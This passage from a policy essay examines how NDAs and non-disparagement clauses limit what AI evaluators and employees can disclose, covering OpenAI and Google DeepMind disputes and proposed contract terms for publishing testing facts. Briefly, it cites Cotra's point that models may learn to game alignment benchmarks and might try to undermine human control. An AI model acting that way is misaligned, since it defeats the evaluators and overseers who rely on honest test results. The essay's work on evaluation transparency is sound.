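Employees have more at stake than most red teamers, since much of their pay may be in company equity. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which they were also forbidden to mention. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

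Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents. Within days of the Vox report, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, but they still had to protect confidential information. Kokotajlo could call OpenAI reckless without fear of losing his equity, but he had no general permission to describe unreleased models or internal meetings.

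In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other terms in OpenAI's staff agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. Rule 21F-17 exists to prevent terms like these. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

Outside testers rarely hold equity, so OpenAI could not have put the same pressure on them. But publicity changed the employees' terms much faster than a court would have, and that was possible only because somebody revealed the terms. Revealing them is harder for an outside assessor whose NDA makes its own terms confidential.

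Telling the company's own board isn't necessarily safe either. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he shared a memo about poor security with the board. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that the company told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned. OpenAI has disputed that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

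### The researchers dismissed in 2026

The more recent dismissals at OpenAI involved an outside evaluator. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). They were Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack; Mikita Balesni, who had worked on OpenAI's own investigation; and Jasmine Wang.

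All three dispute the allegations. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they gave different accounts of why they had lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that IT had not removed it when she asked.

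Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but it didn't describe the violations. It may have had a legitimate reason not to, since employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals. Without the details, though, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished serious misconduct or used a confidentiality policy to remove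 people who were too open with METR.

Even if Korbak's account is entirely right, US whistleblower law might not help him. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to officials and lawyers. An employee who gives METR a document the company didn't want it to have could therefore lose their job, even though METR is bound by confidentiality terms and the public never sees the document.

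The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting what outside evaluators could see. OpenAI didn't end the work, and in November it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. But the letter from the three also said that current employees had become "afraid to speak". If so, evaluators with good publication rights could still struggle to find out whether a release was rushed, because the employees who know the schedule would be reluctant to tell them.

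### The request at Google DeepMind

In November 2026, Google DeepMind employees in the UK asked the company to remove terms that forbid them from ever criticising it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) traces the dispute to Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left in October over Google's growing work on military AI. Liguori told the BBC that she had decided to disregard the restriction. Other British employees then checked their contracts and found similar terms, and dozens joined an internal discussion about them.

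One employee told the Washington Post that the public often has no other way to find out about harms from AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Google answered that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and had recently removed the ban on criticism after employment from contracts for new staff. In *‘Nice face of the devil’*, Breese (2026) calls this a U-turn, but the employees also wanted Google to remove the terms from contracts they had already signed. A signed release would protect them better than Google's statement that it doesn't apply the restriction, because the company could withdraw the statement more easily.

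UK law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure", which can include a warning that someone's health or safety is in danger. But the rules for going to the press are stricter than those for telling an employer or regulator, and a worker might not know whether a disclosure met them until a tribunal decided. An employee quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* said that if the clause can't be enforced, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

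The employees were objecting to a non-disparagement clause, although that headline calls the agreement an NDA. Removing the clause would not free them to reveal confidential test results. Google's change applies to employment contracts, and the company has not said whether it will change the terms for outside red teamers, which remain unpublished.

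## Which terms would let testers inform the public without exposing secrets?

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report to officials, so whether a tester can tell the public "we had four days to test" depends on the wording of the contract. Evaluators proposed a good deal of new wording in 2026, much of it based on AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluation that members of the AI Evaluator Forum developed. Signatories of the forum's open letter of 18 September asked companies to limit the scope of their NDAs and gave AEF-1 as an example of terms that ought to be "standardized, codified, and enforced".

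The letter links to three early adopters, Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All three are evaluators, and people from each signed the letter. An evaluator can turn down a job whose terms fall short of AEF-1, but only a signed contract binds the company.

### A closed list of grounds for redaction

The confidentiality clause that OpenAI published in 2025 makes almost everything a tester learns secret unless an exception applies. An agreement could instead list the only grounds for secrecy in advance and let the tester publish anything the company can't place under one of them.

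The open letter's signatories would allow redactions only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Under its principles, which describe how it meets AEF-1, SecureBio withholds only protected intellectual property and "infohazardous" material, meaning information that is dangerous in itself. SecureBio, rather than the developer, identifies the dangerous material, either by using a reference set called BioTIER or by consulting academics, civil society groups and governments.

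In October 2026, Anthropic agreed with METR on a list of narrow, preset categories for redactions. The November reports don't show how well such a list works because METR noted that Anthropic could still redact "any non-public information" from them.

With a closed list, a company has to predict what it will want to hide. If an embedded evaluator learned that the company was about to buy a chip designer, none of the letter's five grounds would obviously cover this. The company could reasonably ask for another ground covering deals until they are announced, but it should not get one as broad as the "other non-public information" in Transluce's terms with OpenAI.

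Even a short list would leave a lot hidden. Anthropic said it cut METR's November evidence because the details could help other developers progress faster. Much of that evidence would probably count as trade secrets, and so as intellectual property, under the signatories' list too.

### A deadline for the company's review

OpenAI's 2025 publication clause requires written approval and sets no deadline, so the company could block a paper by not answering. The letter's signatories want a "time-limited redaction process" but don't suggest a number of days. The contract also has to specify what happens if the company misses the deadline, because the company loses nothing by being late unless the tester may then publish.

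METR sent the companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* one week before the planned publication date, as "a notice rather than a request for approval". METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. The companies could correct mistakes, which is the best reason for showing them a draft, but they couldn't delay the report.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must give some independent evaluators access to models already on the market. They may not delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing a finding would materially increase the risk. The limit does not cover people who test a model before launch.

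A short deadline carries some risk for the company, because it can't take a secret back after publication. A week may be enough to review a ten-page report but not one based on months of internal data, so the contract could set the review period by the type of report. A review deadline also doesn't limit how long redactions last. The signatories did not ask for redactions to expire, so a detail that a company removes in 2026 could still be missing in 2036.

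### The right to say what is missing

METR set out its general approach to risk assessment in October 2026. According to its November summary of that approach, METR may disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding "depended significantly on redacted information". SecureBio also tells readers whether cuts materially affect its conclusions.

Describing what was cut from a tester's report causes a company some embarrassment and occasionally reveals a little of the secret. Agreeing beforehand on broad labels for the cuts, such as "computing power" or "training data", would reduce that risk.

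But METR's wording works less well for facts about the testing than for facts about the model. Suppose testers find a serious flaw on the first of their four days of access, and the company cuts the sentence about how long they had. Because the finding doesn't depend on that sentence, the testers could truthfully report that no important finding relied on redacted material, and readers still wouldn't know that the company had given them only four days. If the testers could name the subject of each cut, they could write "the company removed the dates of our access", which most readers would find informative.

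### A ban on redacting unfavourable results

Under SecureBio's principles, developers may not use redactions to hide how a model performed or to suppress unflattering results. OpenAI accepted a similar rule for Apollo Research's project. In principle, such a rule still lets a company withhold anything it has a good reason to protect.

The ban is also fairly easy to get round. A company will rarely admit that it wants to cut a passage because it is unflattering, and it can instead point to the non-public information that nearly every finding about an unreleased model includes. SecureBio lets developers identify "confidential business information" for redaction, which sounds broader than the protected intellectual property named elsewhere in its principles.

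A contract can make evasion harder by setting separate rules for conclusions and the evidence behind them. If the company removes the prompts and scores from a section on hacking, the tester should still be allowed to write that the model can break into a small firm's network. Readers would be unable to check the claim, but they would know the tester had made it.

### Telling the board or a regulator

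The letter's signatories want evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with company boards and other privileged oversight bodies. The evaluator would give them the complete findings, including whatever the company cut from the public version. This puts few secrets at risk, since directors already have a duty to protect the company's confidential information. Executives also couldn't soften a bad result before the board heard it.

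A right to speak to directors is of limited use if they don't know enough to question what management tells them. Nathan Labenz could have used such a right in 2022, but the board member he approached had never used GPT-4. Speaking to directors also doesn't inform the public.

Under the EU code's safety chapter, companies must tell the EU's AI Office what access and resources they gave outside evaluators. The AI Office should therefore find out if a company gave evaluators only four days, though it must keep confidential business information to itself. Companies also submit the evaluators' reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict NDA could keep a tester's report from the regulator as well as the public.

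The code's documentation rules would be more useful to a later investigation than to the public now. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies must keep documentation on a model for at least 10 years after its first release and give the AI Office the latest version on request. The code recommends publishing the documentation but does not require it.

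### Publishing the contract

The signatories also want evaluators to be open about the nature of their access and "the broader terms of the evaluation", but OpenAI's 2025 confidentiality clause makes the agreement's own terms secret.

Publishing a blank contract would reveal nothing about how a model works, and the company could black out the fee. The company would lose some bargaining power, since the next evaluator could ask for the best terms anyone else had obtained.

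Publishing the terms of a nondisclosure agreement wouldn't reveal any findings, but it would help people interpret a tester's silence. If people could see that a contract forbids testers to discuss the schedule, they wouldn't assume that a silent tester had been given enough time. Individual testers would benefit most, since a company or vendor could post its standard form online once for all of them. Testers could then discuss the form with a journalist without worrying about revealing it.

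### Safe harbour

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop that called for safe harbours for outside evaluators. In the keynote, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Under a safe harbour, companies must tolerate more attacks on their products and need some way to distinguish researchers from criminals, such as registration. But a safe harbour does little for testers who have signed an NDA, because they already had permission to attack the model and need permission to talk about it.

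Two of the proposals go further and protect evaluators from retaliation. The open letter's signatories want "reasonable protections against retaliatory litigation" for embedded evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, and continued funding in such cases. Companies that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against independent evaluators for testing released models or publishing their findings. To qualify, evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing users' data and following the company's disclosure procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

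Neither proposal would oblige a company to invite a critic back to test its next model before launch.

### Public evidence or a trusted verdict

A company that accepted all these terms could still withhold evidence that was a genuine trade secret. People who want more openness disagree about whether that is good enough.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that these scientists shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions, and "should be able to read our reports and form their own views".

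Her main reason is that the science is immature. An auditor can verify a precise claim if there is an agreed way to check it. Cotra thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned during training to game them. An evaluator who declared a company's practices adequate would be giving an opinion that readers could not check against any standard. So she wants outside investigators to spend less time verifying what companies say and more time producing their own evidence.

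Cotra also expects publication to improve the companies' safety work. Their researchers read one another's papers and system cards to learn how to train and monitor models, but these documents seldom contain enough detail to copy a method. Sharing that detail privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Publication would also bring in scientists from outside the industry, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but have much less to gain from speed. It would also let people scrutinize the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

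Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada similarly recommends that evaluators "maximize transparency" by default and, where feasible, publish enough for other evaluators to replicate their work.

Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that people can't judge whether to trust a system from public information alone, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors with deep access to verify companies' claims. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. The public would rely on the verdict and its assurance level, much as investors rely on audited accounts without seeing the invoices.

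Anthropic took a position between these two in October. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it is having evaluators share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead. A month later, Anthropic's redactions left the public with far more of METR's conclusions than of the evidence.

I think Cotra has the better argument for now. Investors can rely on an auditor's verdict because accountants have detailed rules about what counts as revenue, and an auditor who approves false accounts can lose their licence. Evaluators of frontier AI have few such rules, and they won't develop good ones if nobody else can see what they based their verdicts on.

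Her argument is weaker when the evidence would also help competitors build more powerful models. Rivals can become safer by copying a company's published method for monitoring its agents, but they can also copy its findings about which uses of AI speed up research most. Publishing evidence about safeguards while withholding evidence about research methods would often be a decent compromise, but it fails when the speed of research is the risk under investigation. In that case, a second evaluator with the same access would be the best substitute for publication. The open letter's signatories ask companies to embed several evaluators and let them say where their conclusions differ.

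Cotra also accepts that reports will be incomplete, because intellectual property may be redacted and evaluators have limited time. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thought a careful reader's interpretation of the report would be "about as good as mine".

### Would looser terms mean less access?

Companies can reply that they would have to show testers less if testers were free to publish more. This is a strong objection. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power in autumn 2026 knowing that it could redact the results. Without that right, it might have withheld the data, and METR could not then have reached the same conclusions. Transluce accepted a similar trade over OpenAI's internal-only models. Limited access makes evaluations less accurate, since evaluators may miss a dangerous ability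 or overestimate one.

Testers can sometimes get wider access without giving up publication rights, though. In October 2026, METR got wider access to Anthropic and stronger publication rights in the same agreement. Anthropic badly needed credible evaluators at the time, so it may not offer such good terms once public attention moves elsewhere.

The companies' argument is also much weaker for facts about the testing than for evidence about a model. Testers know how long they had without being shown anything confidential, so a company can keep them from knowing only by not inviting them. Some companies might do that to avoid a headline about a four-day test. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by requiring every system card to state who outside the company tested the model and for how long, or that nobody did. The EU code partly addresses this, because a company that uses no outside evaluators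 has to justify that to the AI Office, though not to the public.

### "We had four days to test"

Most evaluators would not want to say this before launch, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) puts the timing of such tests in the most restricted category. Once the model is on sale, the timing can no longer reveal the release date.

The table shows whether each term, added to a contract like OpenAI's 2025 agreement, would let a tester publish the sentence after launch.

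| Term | Could the tester publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of grounds | Yes, if the list also limits the NDA | The length of a finished test is hardly intellectual property, private data or a security risk |
| Deadline for review | Not by itself | It limits how long the company can take, not what it can cut |
| Right to disclose cuts | No | The tester could say only that something was missing |
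| Ban on redacting unfavourable results | Probably not | A schedule isn't a test result |
| Access to the board or a regulator | No | The people who hear it would keep it confidential |
| Publication of the contract's terms | No | Readers would learn only whether the tester was free to say it |
| Safe harbour | Only if it covers facts about the testing | Most versions protect attacks on a model or findings about it |
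| SecureBio's rule on access | Yes | SecureBio discloses the "access window" for each assessment |

The condition on the closed list matters because a redaction list normally applies only to a report that the company reviews. If the rest of the NDA stays the same, an evaluator could write "we had four days" in the report, but a freelance red teamer, who isn't writing a report, still couldn't tell a journalist that.

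SecureBio's rule is the most useful one to copy. SecureBio states how long it had access, which versions of the model it had and, if the access was insufficient, how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. The explanation matters because four days may be plenty for a minor update. "We had four days and ran out of time to test the model's advice on growing viruses" is much more informative than the number alone.

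SecureBio can follow its own principles only if the developer's contract allows it. A company could settle this for every tester with one clause: "Once the model is on sale, the tester may state the dates of access, the versions tested, any request for more time and the company's reply." For models that never go on sale, the clause would need a fallback date, perhaps six months after the test. The company could still protect its architecture, its customers' data and any working attack. A chemist hired for 20 hours would have the same right as METR to say that the time was too short.
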